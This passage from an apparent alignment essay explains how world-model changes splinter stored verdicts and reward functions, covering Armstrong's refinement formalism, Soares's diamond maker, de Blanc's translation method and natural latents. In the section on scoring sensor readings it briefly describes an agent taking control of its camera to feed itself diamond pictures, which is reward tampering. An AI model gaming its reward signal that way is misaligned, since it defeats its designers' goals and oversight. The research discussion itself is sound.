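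An auditor who read the case base would find nothing wrong, because the two verdicts concern an employee and a toddler. She would have to test the measure itself, for example by changing only the teenager's sex and checking whether the similarity score changes, and such tests would catch only the prejudices she thought to look for.

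## How a new world model unsettles stored examples

An audit of a similarity measure holds only while the measure stays the same, and a system that keeps learning will eventually describe its cases differently. Stuart Armstrong, who had shown with Mindermann that behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences, discusses this in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). He regards a gain in capability as a change of world model, since a system that understands more can do more. If the model changes but the system's goals keep their original definitions, he expects the result to go "hideously wrong". His prediction is too strong for some changes of world model but about right for others.

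### What can change

The mildest change to a world model is that it gets better at predicting. Suppose the assistant that handles a family's messages learns that whatever it sends to the father's inbox also appears on a tablet in the kitchen. It still describes cases by relationship and sensitivity, and the similarities between cases haven't changed. Only its predictions about the results of its actions have. A verdict about an outcome, such as "only a parent should know", still applies, because the assistant can look for another action with that outcome. But a verdict about an action, such as "send it to Dad's inbox", may no longer apply, because whoever gave it was picturing a different result.

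The assistant may also acquire a new feature, such as the age of the person a message is about. The old records lack this information unless somebody can add it, and the assistant has to decide how much weight to give the feature.

In the most drastic change, the old features disappear. The assistant might stop sorting people into parents and employers and instead track who depends on whom for money, care or permission, which could well predict people's behaviour better. But the verdict in the toddler case is about a parent, and the new model has no such category until somebody redefines "parent" in the model's new terms.

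The distinctions between these changes depend partly on how we describe the system. In most deep neural networks, the designers fix the layout and training changes only the numbers inside it. Such a network can learn to tell teenagers from toddlers without formally gaining a feature. The change matters for stored examples if the system now distinguishes situations that it used to treat as the same.

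### Unfamiliar inputs

A system can also make mistakes without any change to its model, when it receives an input unlike its training data. Armstrong closely linked his theory of model changes to this standard problem in machine learning, and a commenter objected with the example of a classifier trained only on pictures of black cats and white dogs. The classifier learns to go by colour, so it labels a white cat as a dog, although its features and probabilities have not changed. On this view, unfamiliar inputs come from outside the system and are different from changes the system makes to its own model.

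Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since insights about one problem might well apply to the other. The commenter replied that it matters for prevention. Designers can address unfamiliar inputs by improving the agent's surroundings or helping it notice when its inputs are unfamiliar. They can address bad updates by building the learning system so that dangerous ones are less likely. The commenter conceded that once either problem has started, the options may be much the same, such as switching the agent off. Armstrong said that he cared most about what the agent could do for itself at that point, preferably while still running.

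A system with stored examples has reason to distinguish problems caused by new inputs from problems caused by a new world model. If the model hasn't changed, an assistant will treat last week's messages as it did last week, so only new inputs can cause new errors. But a new model can reverse the assistant's decision on a message it previously handled correctly. Replaying old cases can therefore expose a bad update, but it can't show how the system will handle unfamiliar inputs, such as a white cat when all the stored examples are black cats.

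### The diamond maker

Soares worked out how replacing an agent's ontology could affect it when its goal is very simple: making diamond. The programmers have an atomic model of physics. They label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms that are covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. To apply those labels, the system has to find the atoms in any outcome it considers, so the programmers inspect its world model and write a tool that identifies them.

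Then the system adopts nuclear physics, and the basic objects in its model become protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms. A person would say that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along. But the tool can only identify carbon in the old format, so it finds none and scores every world 0, whether or not it contains diamond.

One might expect such an agent to do nothing. It doesn't, because it isn't completely certain of nuclear physics. Suppose it gives a probability of one in a million to worlds that have primitive atoms after all, hidden somewhere. In those worlds, running a diamond press would yield 10 units of diamond, and some bizarre plan that makes sense only there would yield 1,000. The expected scores are

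$$0.999999 \times 0 + 0.000001 \times 10 = 0.00001$$

for the press and 0.001 for the bizarre plan. Both numbers are tiny, but the agent only compares them, so it chooses the bizarre plan. Everything that it believes about the likely world has dropped out of the decision.

In a related thought experiment, the agent has unlimited computing power but can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts, so it needs an atomic universe in which its camera would record those results. The simplest such universe may contain an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the pictures to the camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer, and we don't know how it would do that.

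This agent seems deluded, while Soares's agent merely seems to have lost interest in the real world, but their choices come from the same sum. Write $P(w)$ for the probability of world $w$ and $U(w,a)$ for the utility of action $a$ there, and suppose that every world without primitive atoms has the same utility $c$ whatever the agent does:

$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(w,a) \;=\; c \cdot P(\text{no atoms}) \;+ \sum_{w\ \text{atomic}} P(w)\,U(w,a)$$

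The first term on the right is the same for every action, so removing it by setting the probability of those worlds to zero doesn't change which action the agent chooses. An agent that assigns zero probability to nuclear physics therefore behaves like one that believes in it but has no values in those worlds, so long as both rank the atomic worlds alike.

The example is deliberately unrealistic. No practical system would model everything atom by atom. It would model wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry, and the concept "diamond" might stay intact at one level while another changed. Soares therefore suspects that a solution will need a better understanding of world models with several levels. However, the tool could break just as thoroughly without a discovery in physics if the system merely found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, which is likely to happen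 much sooner.

A case base can fail in a similar way. The similarity-weighted average divides by the total similarity, so it ignores how small that total is. Suppose the assistant's new ontology makes the message very dissimilar to all its old cases, with a similarity of 0.000001 to the employee case and 0.00000001 to the toddler case. The score is still −0.98, so the assistant refuses with near certainty because of a precedent that hardly resembles the message. Requiring a minimum similarity would catch this failure, but someone would have to think of adding that requirement.

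### Armstrong's definitions

Armstrong wanted a way to describe such changes without assuming that anyone has the final, correct model of the world. He set out his definitions in *Technical model refinement formalism* and later revised them. A model is

$$M = \{F, E, Q\}$$

where $F$ is a set of features, $E$ is the set of environments (the combinations of feature values that the model is meant to cover), and $Q$ is a probability distribution that predicts some facts from others. For an ideal gas, $F$ contains pressure, volume, temperature and amount of substance, $E$ covers ordinary temperatures and pressures, and $Q$ is the gas law.

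A second model $M^* = \{F^*, E^*, Q^*\}$ is a refinement of $M$ if it covers everything that $M$ covered and is at least as good there, by some mixture of accuracy and simplicity that Armstrong leaves open. To compare the two, he needs a map $q$ that takes each environment in some part of $E^*$, written $E^*_0$, to the old environment it corresponds to. Every old environment must have at least one counterpart. The new model's predictions, translated back, are

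$$Q^*_0(E_1 \mid E_2) = Q^*\big(q^{-1}(E_1) \mid q^{-1}(E_2)\big)$$

where $q^{-1}(E_1)$ collects all the new environments that correspond to the old set $E_1$. In the gas example, the van der Waals equation adds a feature for the volume that the molecules themselves take up, which differs from gas to gas. A litre of gas becomes a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen, and $q$ simply forgets which.

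The changes that the assistant can undergo then look like this:

| Change | Features $F$ | Environments $E$ | Predictions $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better predictions | Same | Same | Better |
| Wider range of inputs | Same | More | Same on the old ones |
| New feature | Old ones and more | Old ones divided more finely, perhaps with others added | At least as good |
| Replaced ontology | Different | Need a map $q$ to the old ones | At least as good |

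Armstrong also counts the second row as a refinement, and his example is the move from a training environment to a broader test environment. This classification explains why he was reluctant to separate unfamiliar inputs from changes of model. The definitions help least with the last row, a replaced ontology, because they apply only once somebody has supplied $q$. The diamond maker failed because nobody had supplied it.

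Now suppose that the agent has a reward function $R$ on the old model. A refactoring is a reward function $R^*$ on the new model that agrees with it wherever the old model applied:

$$R^*(e^*) = R\big(q(e^*)\big) \quad \text{for every } e^* \text{ in } E^*_0$$

This is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't constrain $R^*$ outside $E^*_0$, where the agent has no examples.

### Red cubes and blue eggs

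Armstrong illustrates this with two kinds of object that he borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk. A "rube" is a red, smooth cube that stays dark when the lights are off. A "blegg" is a blue, furry egg that glows. The old model has only colour and texture, and its reward function counts red objects. The new model also has shape and glow. Write each feature as 1 if the object has it and 0 if it doesn't. Then any reward function of the form

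$$R^* = \alpha\,\text{red} + \beta\,\text{smooth} + \gamma\,\text{cube} + \delta\,\text{dark}, \qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma+\delta = 1$$

is a refactoring. An ordinary rube has all four features, so it scores the sum of the weights, which is 1. An ordinary blegg has none of them and scores 0.

As long as every object is an ordinary rube or blegg, the choice of weights makes no difference. More detail needn't make a difference either. If the new model divides the colours into red, reddish-purple, bluish-purple and blue, and the purplish rubes are still smooth dark cubes, the refactorings all agree. The trouble starts when a red, furry cube that doesn't glow comes down the line:

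| Reward function | Rube | Blegg | Red furry cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Smooth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter of each feature | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

All four rows fit the old labels perfectly, including the last, which counts redness against an object. This is splintering, and one such object among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs is enough to cause it. Adding more ordinary rubes to the training data wouldn't help.

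Armstrong's example of happy faces on AXRP has the same structure. Every picture of a smiling person has the word "happy" written on it, and every picture of an unsmiling person has "sad". A reward function for the word and a reward function for the smile agree on all these pictures, but they disagree on a picture of a frowning person with "happy" written on it.

People's own concepts can split into several too. Armstrong imagines an ancient Greek AI that Homer has programmed to increase honour. Honour would have seemed a single thing to Homer, but later readers find that the word covers reputation, chastity, personal integrity and a readiness for vengeance, which no longer go together. Stored examples that Homer had labelled "honourable" would fit several of these meanings about equally well.

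### What makes a refactoring natural

The definition so far counts too many changes as splintering. Suppose that the new object is an ordinary rube. One reward function counts all red objects, and another counts all red objects except the new one. Both are refactorings because they agree on everything in the old model, but they disagree about the new rube. By this standard, every change would splinter every reward function, even if the agent only kept looking at the same objects for a few more seconds.

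Goodman, who criticized the notion of similarity, had earlier found the same problem with induction. He defined "grue" to apply to green things examined before some future date and to blue things not examined by then. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, yet nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue.

Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" refactorings, which are simple to express in terms of the new features and match the old reward function closely, though not necessarily perfectly, on the old environments. This rules out "every red object but that one", which is more complicated than "every red object". A change of model splinters the reward function if several natural refactorings exist and disagree about situations that can occur.

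This gives the right answer for the extra rube, but it depends heavily on what "simple" means, as Armstrong admits. He suggests that simplicity might be measured by the length of the shortest program, and that naturalness and splintering should be matters of degree. How much mismatch to accept on the old environments is also an open question.

How simple a rule is also depends on the model's features, as his temperature example shows. If the new model records how far a room is from standard temperature, "standard temperature is good" is about as short as a rule can be. If it records degrees, that rule has to include a particular number, so "warmer is better" is shorter. The same world and the same old labels can therefore have different natural refactorings, depending on which feature a programmer happened to choose or a training run happened to produce. Armstrong and Mindermann had already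 encountered this dependence on the language of description when they tried to find the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour.

The simple answer may also be wrong. A commenter imagined a factory whose manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave those two alone, but the naturalness requirement is meant to exclude exceptions like "sort every rube except that one". If the robot's model has a feature for being on display, the exception becomes simple. So a good refactoring depends on having the right features, which the definition can't supply.

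The formalism is still useful because it distinguishes harmless new features from dangerous ones and locates the danger in new combinations of features. But engineers can't yet use it to determine whether a given update has splintered anything, because two engineers with different ideas of simplicity could disagree about the same update.

### One new feature in the case base

An agent that learns from stored cases may have no explicit reward function to refactor, but its similarity measure can splinter in the same way. In the medical-message example, weights of 2 on relationship and 1 on sensitivity made the teenager's message more similar to the toddler case than to the employee case, so it scored +0.46 and went to her parent.

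Now the assistant's world model gains a feature for age, with one value for small children and another for everybody old enough to manage some of their own affairs. The teenager and the employee have the same value. The toddler differs by 1. If $w$ is the weight on age, the similarity to the employee case stays at $e^{-2}$, or 0.14, and the similarity to the toddler case becomes

$$s_B = e^{-(1+w)}$$

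At $w = 0$ the similarity is still 0.37 and the score is still +0.46. At $w = 1$ the similarity falls to 0.14, which makes the two cases equally close, so the score is 0. At $w = 2$ the similarity falls to 0.05 and the score to −0.46. The assistant now withholds the message, even though the verdicts, the old weights and the wording of the message are unchanged.

The stored verdicts can't set the new weight, since they came into use before the feature existed. It might seem that the assistant could fill in the ages and learn the weight by hiding one case at a time, as it could for the other weights. Take the same three cases as before, including the one in which an employer may not know where an employee is. Both employer cases concern someone old enough to manage, and the only parent case concerns a toddler. Relationship and age therefore always differ together, and the error depends only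 on the sum of their weights. With the weight on sensitivity kept at 1:

| Weight on relationship | Weight on age | Leave-one-out error | Score of the teenager's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4.35 | +0.46 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.35 | −0.46 |
| 0 | 2 | 4.35 | −0.91 |

Like the red furry cube, the teenager has a combination of features that none of the stored cases contains. She has the toddler's relationship to the recipient but is the employee's age. One verdict about another teenager and her parent would help more in deciding her case than a hundred more verdicts about toddlers and employees.

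Until then the designers have to choose a weight, and no choice is neutral. Leaving it at 0 treats age as irrelevant, while giving the new feature a standard weight of 1 produces a tie. In *How toy models of ontology changes can be misleading*, Armstrong argues that old preferences leave such new cases undefined, and that any formula that produces an answer adds unstated assumptions. He would rather have designers work out how they want the preferences to extend and build that in. For the assistant, this means that someone should decide how to treat teenagers rather than leave it to a default weight.

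A new feature, such as the day of the week, doesn't change the score if both stored cases differ from the message by the same amount on that feature, because both similarities then shrink by the same factor.

But a new feature can also cause errors even if it adds no information. Suppose the new model splits sensitivity into "medical" and "embarrassing", and the toddler case differs from the message by 1 on both. If each half gets the old weight of 1, the assistant counts the same difference twice. The similarity to the toddler case drops to 0.14, and the score is 0 again. Someone who noticed this could give each half a weight of ½, but the double counting would be much harder to notice in a large world model that learns its own features.

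### Scoring only sensor readings

Designers could try to avoid these problems by basing the reward function only on things that no update will remove. The commenter who raised the black cats recommended limiting it to sensor readings and the agent's motor commands. Even if the agent's beliefs about atoms change, its camera still produces a grid of pixels. The commenter considers this approach common already, since the reward signal in ordinary reinforcement learning is itself a reading whose meaning stays fixed.

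de Blanc had rejected this because a signal is only a proxy for what the builders want. The diamond maker shows how much the proxy can cost. Nobody can write "diamond" in pixels, so the reward function would have to favour pictures of diamonds, and the cheapest way to get those is to take control of the camera and feed it pictures. Similarly, an agent that scores pictures by the word "happy" has no need to make anyone smile. Soares grants that an agent with a reward signal may behave as intended, but only until it can gain decisive control over the signal.

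That objection is strongest for very capable agents. A family's message assistant may have few ways to fake its own inputs, but those inputs can still be ambiguous. They are raw text, and the same request may be worded almost identically whether it comes from a mother or an employer. To tell the two apart, the assistant has to infer who is asking, using the world model that the designers were trying to leave out.

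The readings aren't permanent either. De Blanc's method for translating between models assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, and he listed replacing them among the unsolved problems. A household that switched from typed messages to speech would have to start again.

### Keeping the old model for evaluation

A commenter on an earlier post by Armstrong suggested another approach, letting the agent build any new model to make predictions but assign value only in terms of its original concepts. Another commenter replied that people seem to do this. Someone who learns that her friends consist of cells still cares about them as friends.

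Under this approach, the message assistant predicts what will happen using everything it knows, including ages. It then describes the result by relationship and sensitivity alone and scores that description with the old weights. The teenager's message scores +0.46 before and after the update. Old verdicts stay exactly as reliable as they were, and the designers can test them once instead of after every update.

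In Armstrong's notation, the agent uses $R(q(e^*))$ as its reward, so it needs $q$ to translate every outcome it might consider into the old model. This is easy when $q$ only has to drop the age column. Describing a nuclear outcome in terms of primitive atoms is the diamond maker's original problem, and the anchor doesn't help with it. Some new situations may have no description in the old model.

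Even where the translation works, the agent's value judgements ignore whatever it has learned since. If the parents would want a teenager to have more privacy than a toddler, the assistant will keep treating the two alike, although it can now tell them apart. The commenter who proposed the anchor also offered a looser version, in which the agent may adopt new concepts for its values only once the old and new concepts give the same answers to questions of value. That guards against careless translations, but it would also prevent the assistant from giving teenagers more privacy, because there the new answer ought to differ from the old.

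The gap between the two models also grows more dangerous as the agent gets better at planning. Soares quotes a warning from Stuart Russell that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. He also describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit on real hardware. The designers expected the circuit to produce its own oscillation, but the algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines. The score depended only on the output, and the search could use the whole physical board. An agent that plans with a rich new model but whose objective is defined in a sparse old one is in a similar position, except that it can find what the objective leaves out by reasoning instead of by trial and error.

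## Translating a reward function from the old model to the new

Armstrong's refactorings and the plan of keeping the old model for evaluation both need a map from the new model's states to the old model's, but neither includes a method for producing one. De Blanc had proposed a method in 2011. A programmer writes a utility function for one model she understands. Then, before anyone switches the agent on, an algorithm translates the function into every other model the agent might adopt.

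### Two models that simulate each other

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world enters a new state, and the agent gets an observation that depends on that state. A model has one table $T^x$ for each action $x$, in which each column lists the probabilities of the next state given one present state. It also has one table $A$, in which each column lists the probabilities of each observation given one state. The old model has tables $T_0^x$ and $A_0$, and the new model has $T_1^x$ and $A_1$.

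The map $\phi$ is also a table, with a column for each new state. The column divides a total weight of 1 among the old states that the new state might correspond to. If the old reward function gives $R(i)$ to old state $i$, the translated reward for new state $j$ is

$$R^*(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\,R(i)$$

A new state that is an equal blend of two old ones gets the average of their rewards.

De Blanc wanted $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, since the names of the states are arbitrary. Two models with identical structure should get a one-to-one pairing of their states, and two nearly identical models should get a nearly one-to-one pairing. A one-to-one pairing works in both directions, so he added a second map from old states to new ones. He called it $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be an exact inverse of $\phi$.

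With a good pair of maps, each model can simulate the other. To predict the effect of action $x$ in the new model, the agent can translate its present state into old terms with $\phi$, apply $T_0^x$, and translate back with $\phi^{-1}$. The result should be close to what $T_1^x$ gives directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. The models should also predict the same observations, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$, and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ should be close to $A_0$.

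For closeness he used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares a true distribution $p$ with an approximation $q$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two agree. If something is certain to happen and the approximation gives it a 50% chance, the divergence is 1 bit, and it grows without limit as that chance falls towards zero. De Blanc adds up the divergences of all the columns.

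The formula printed in his paper doesn't match his description of it. It has $\phi^{-1}A_0\phi$ where the description asks for $A_0\phi$, and the corridor example below shows the problem: $\phi^{-1}$ has four columns there and $A_0$ has three rows, so nobody could multiply them. With the observation terms that he describes, the two maps should minimise

$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\big) + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi\big) + \sum_x D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x\phi^{-1}\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}\big)$$

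### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and a step into the end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensors show whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements until none helps. The search got stuck at several different solutions. The best $\phi$ after ten runs was:

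| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the goal is to stand on one particular old square, that square's row gives the translated rewards. The bottom row assigns 1 to the new right end and 0 to every other square, so an agent with those rewards walks to the end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

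The translation preserves the goal because the agent can see the right end. If the map sent half of new square 4 to the old right end, the old model would predict a 50% chance of seeing the right end from new square 4. The agent never sees it from there, so that column would add one bit to the total.

Suppose the programmer had wanted the agent on the third square. The row for that square gives the new squares 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent goes to the fourth. In the old corridor, the third square was both third from the left and next to the right end, but in the new corridor those are different squares. The inner squares all look alike to the sensors, so the agent can tell them apart only by where its moves lead, and one step right from new square 4 reaches the end, just as it did from old square 3. If the programmer had chosen the third square because of a charging socket three squares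 from the left wall, the agent would go past the socket.

This is a small case of splintering, and the algorithm's output doesn't reveal it. The fourth square gets a score of 1, just as the right end did when the translation was sound. The 0.496 measures how much the new middle square behaves like one old square and how much like another. It doesn't reveal the problem either, because it isn't a probability that expresses doubt about the agent's position. The agent knows which square it is on. De Blanc gives no reason why a blend of two squares should be worth the average of their rewards.

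The old model's four squares can't exactly reproduce the new model's five. In the new model, an agent that steps right from the middle square always arrives at square 4. Predicting the same step through the old model, using de Blanc's two maps, gives a 36% chance of square 4 and a 50% chance of the right end. The algorithm minimizes the total error, which doesn't depend on the reward function, so a map could predict very well overall and still go wrong in the one state that the programmer cared about.

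The method can also fail completely for things the agent never observes. Suppose both models include a sealed box that holds either a ring or a pebble, and the contents don't affect anything the agent does or sees. Swapping "ring" and "pebble" in both maps leaves every term of the formula unchanged, so an agent meant to value the ring is equally likely to end up valuing the pebble.

The psychologists Goldstone and Rogosky had studied a related problem in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (2002). They presented an algorithm that matches the concepts of two people, theories or cultures by how the concepts inside each relate to one another. They contrasted this with the view that a concept gets its meaning from its connection to the outside world. De Blanc's formula uses both internal relations and connections to the outside world. In the corridor,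 the observations fix the two ends and the relations between squares place the others, which is why the ends translate well and the third square doesn't.

He described the method as a starting point and said it can't yet handle continuous models or steps of different lengths, among other things. Size is a more immediate obstacle. A model with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states, and if the agent learns one more feature, $\phi$ has over two trillion entries.

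### Concepts that a new model has to contain

Translating one valued concept might not require matching every state. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that guarantee a concept in one model can be recovered from another, however different the second model's internals are. They note that concepts seem to carry over in practice, since children learn words from a few examples and separately trained neural networks seem to develop similar representations.

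Their setting is two models of the same environment, which can be an agent's model before and after an update. Each contains latent variables, meaning things that the model infers and the sensors don't report directly. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observable parts of the world, $\Lambda$ a concept in the old model, and $\Lambda^*$ the latent variables of the new one. The guarantee relies on three conditions:

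- **Agreement on observables.** Both models give the same probabilities for $X_1$ and $X_2$ together.
- **Mediation.** The latent variables explain everything that the two parts have in common, so for someone who knows them, $X_1$ contains no further information about $X_2$. In symbols, $P(X_1,X_2 \mid \Lambda^*) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda^*)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda^*)$, and likewise for $\Lambda$.
- **Redundancy.** Either part is enough to work out the concept, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.

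Wentworth and Lorell call a concept that satisfies mediation and redundancy a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Measuring any small region gives the same good estimate of the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the exact motion of the molecules in one region provides practically no information about the motion in another, as long as the regions aren't too close together.

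The theorem is that if the old concept is a natural latent and the new model meets the other conditions, then $\Lambda$ is a function of $\Lambda^*$. The proof for the exact case starts by fixing any value of $\Lambda^*$. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are then independent, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$, because each uses only one of the parts. By redundancy, these two functions are also always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so each value of $\Lambda^*$ allows just one value of $\Lambda$.

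Suppose the new model's variables left the gas equally likely to be at 20 or 25 degrees. The two regions are independent given those variables, so the new model would predict that half the time one region is at 20 degrees and the other at 25. The old model predicts that this never happens, and the two models make the same predictions about the regions. So the new model must contain something that distinguishes 20 degrees from 25.

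Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that only natural latents come with such a guarantee. A new model could use a complete description of $X_1$ as its latent variable, because that trivially explains whatever $X_1$ shares with $X_2$. The old concept can be translated into that model only if it can be determined from $X_1$ alone. By the same argument, it must also be possible to determine the concept from $X_2$ alone. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

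This partly helps de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent when it switches to quantum physics. The new model doesn't have to contain classical atoms. If it predicts two parts of the gas equally well and explains why they match, it represents the temperature somewhere. A room with an open window is harder because its two halves may have different temperatures, in which case no single number can be read from both.

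Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem has an approximate version. If mediation fails by $\epsilon_{med}$ bits and each part leaves at most $\epsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about the concept, then

$$H(\Lambda \mid \Lambda^*) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\,\epsilon_{red}$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the old concept for someone who knows the new variables. Wentworth and Lorell worked through a case in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does it again. The two batches nearly always give the same majority, except when the coin is almost fair. Redundancy fails by 0.058 bits and mediation doesn't fail at all, so anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about the majority. Complete ignorance would be 1 bit.

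### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem shows that a function from the new variables to the old concept exists, but not how to find it, and the function may be very complicated. If the new model describes every molecule, the function has to calculate a temperature from those descriptions, and a diamond maker's programmers would still have to write the equivalent function for carbon. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would have to work out for themselves which words go with which natural latents.

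The theorem also doesn't imply that the things people value are natural latents. Whether a family message is private may depend on one word at the end, which the first half doesn't reveal. Sensor readings may not distinguish the owner's grandmother's mug from an identical replacement. A comment on the online version of *Natural Latents* makes the general point that people often care about things that typical sensor readings don't come close to determining. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that the theory still has too few examples worked out in enough detail, and that the mathematics is too loosely linked to actual concepts. That criticism seems fair, since temperature and the bias of a coin were quantities in exact theories long before anyone called them natural.

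Exact natural latents are rare even among simple quantities. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) describes two people who watch the same room through cameras in opposite corners. The contents of the room should be a natural latent, because each person can work them out alone and they explain why the two pictures match. But 1% of noise is enough to rule out an exact one. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) explains why, using two older measures from information theory. Mediation sets a minimum for how much information the concept must contain, and redundancy sets a maximum. For most pairs of variables, the minimum is higher than the maximum. The approximate theorem still covers mild noise, but every practical use depends on the error terms being small.

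When the world model changes, the hardest condition to meet is agreement on observables. An agent usually adopts a new model because it predicts something differently. The theorem allows this as long as the two models agree exactly about the parts $X_1$ and $X_2$. Wentworth and Lorell had shown in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) what can go wrong when the models only nearly agree.

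Their example is a channel that takes in a million-bit message. One agent is almost sure that the output copies the input. Another is almost sure that the channel is broken and the output is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$, or about one in a quadrillion. By the Kullback-Leibler measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, which is small compared with a million. For the first agent, the whole message is a natural latent, because either end of the channel reveals it. For the second agent, the two ends share no information, so its natural latent is empty, even though the two agents' predictions are close by the standard measure.

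An agent could move between these positions quickly. If the second agent sees the first 50 bits of output match the input, the odds that the channel works rise to even. Ten more matching bits raise them to about a thousand to one in favor.

Some readers doubted that this was a flaw. They argued that one clever experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, and that a good theory of concepts should allow for this. Others suggested that a sensible agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis and weigh the hypotheses against each other. Both points are reasonable about learning in general, but stored examples have to remain usable after exactly those updates in which a little evidence changes a lot. Wentworth and Lorell later found a way to construct latents that has a bound for models that disagree slightly, but the bound gets worse as the number of variables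 grows, and they called it mediocre.

### Concepts at several levels

Soares suspected that translating goals would require world models with several levels, but a natural latent is a single undivided concept. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with many concepts at once. Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) describes the theory's aims as close to those of natural latents, and *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* works out the connection.

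In this theory, a model attaches each latent variable to the set of observations it helps produce. For any group of observations, one adds up the uncertainty in each variable that contributes to the group and compares the sum with the uncertainty in the group. The closer the two are, the less irrelevant material the model's concepts contain.

The summary illustrates this with 36 points in a plane. They form four clusters of the same shape, and the clusters form two groups. A model with separate variables for the group centres, the cluster centres and the shape scores well for most sets of points. A model that produces each point from all the earlier ones scores badly for most sets, as does one that produces every point from a single random vector.

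If two models score perfectly, each concept in one model, bundled with the broader concepts above it, is a function of the matching bundle in the other. The agreement between natural latents is the special case in which one concept covers all the observations. If the scores are slightly imperfect, information may leak into neighbouring concepts, and recovering the original may require a somewhat larger bundle.

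This is a better fit for values, since "teenager" falls under "person" and a verdict may depend on either. But both models have to be well organised in this sense, and predicting well doesn't ensure that they are. The model that builds each point from its predecessors can predict the points well, and language models generate text the same way, one piece at a time. A network might still represent the clusters internally, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

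Zheng et al. (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, put the main condition on the data instead. They show that a learner can identify hidden concepts without assuming what kind of concepts they are, if the classes in its data are diverse enough. If only part of the data is diverse enough, the learner is still guaranteed to identify some of the concepts. Varied examples similarly helped with recovering a reward function from demonstrations.

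### Values about things that may not exist

All these results start from things that someone can observe. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that the inputs to a person's values are variables in her world model, most of which she infers rather than observes. For example, she may hope that a man who went missing ten years ago is living happily somewhere, although she will never find out. She wants this to be true, so an AI that only convinced her of it would not give her what she wants.

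Labelled examples can mislead an AI even before its world model changes. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. Some of the worlds include a genocide in a distant country. She ranks such a world low if one of its pictures shows a news broadcast about mass graves, but otherwise she doesn't notice the genocide. An AI that fits her rankings learns that she wants genocides kept out of the news. To learn what she actually values, it would have to know which variable in its own model her rankings poorly estimate.

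Some of her variables may not correspond to anything. Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts and wants them to actually be happy. If ghosts don't exist, an AI that relies on her world model will make bad predictions, and an AI that relies on its own will have no input for her reward function.

One reply is that someone who wants ghosts to be happy if they exist can go on wanting that after she stops believing in them, so there is no crisis. This works as long as she has other values. If the AI assigns a one-in-a-million chance that ghosts exist, a séance adds almost nothing to the expected score, so even a small benefit to her living relatives outweighs it. Soares's diamond maker had no other values that could outweigh its original goal in this way.

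Someone whose values nearly all rest on a false belief is in a similar position. Suppose a woman justifies most of what she does by saying that it pleases her ancestors, who she thinks are watching. If she learns that they aren't, she might give up those values, keep them without the justification, or come to think of pleasing her ancestors as respecting their memory. Or she might keep most of them and revise the few that the belief had distorted. A reasonable person could do any of these, and which one an AI follows may depend on what it happened to store. An AI that stored only her verdicts will keep up every ritual, while one that also stored her reasons may drop them all.

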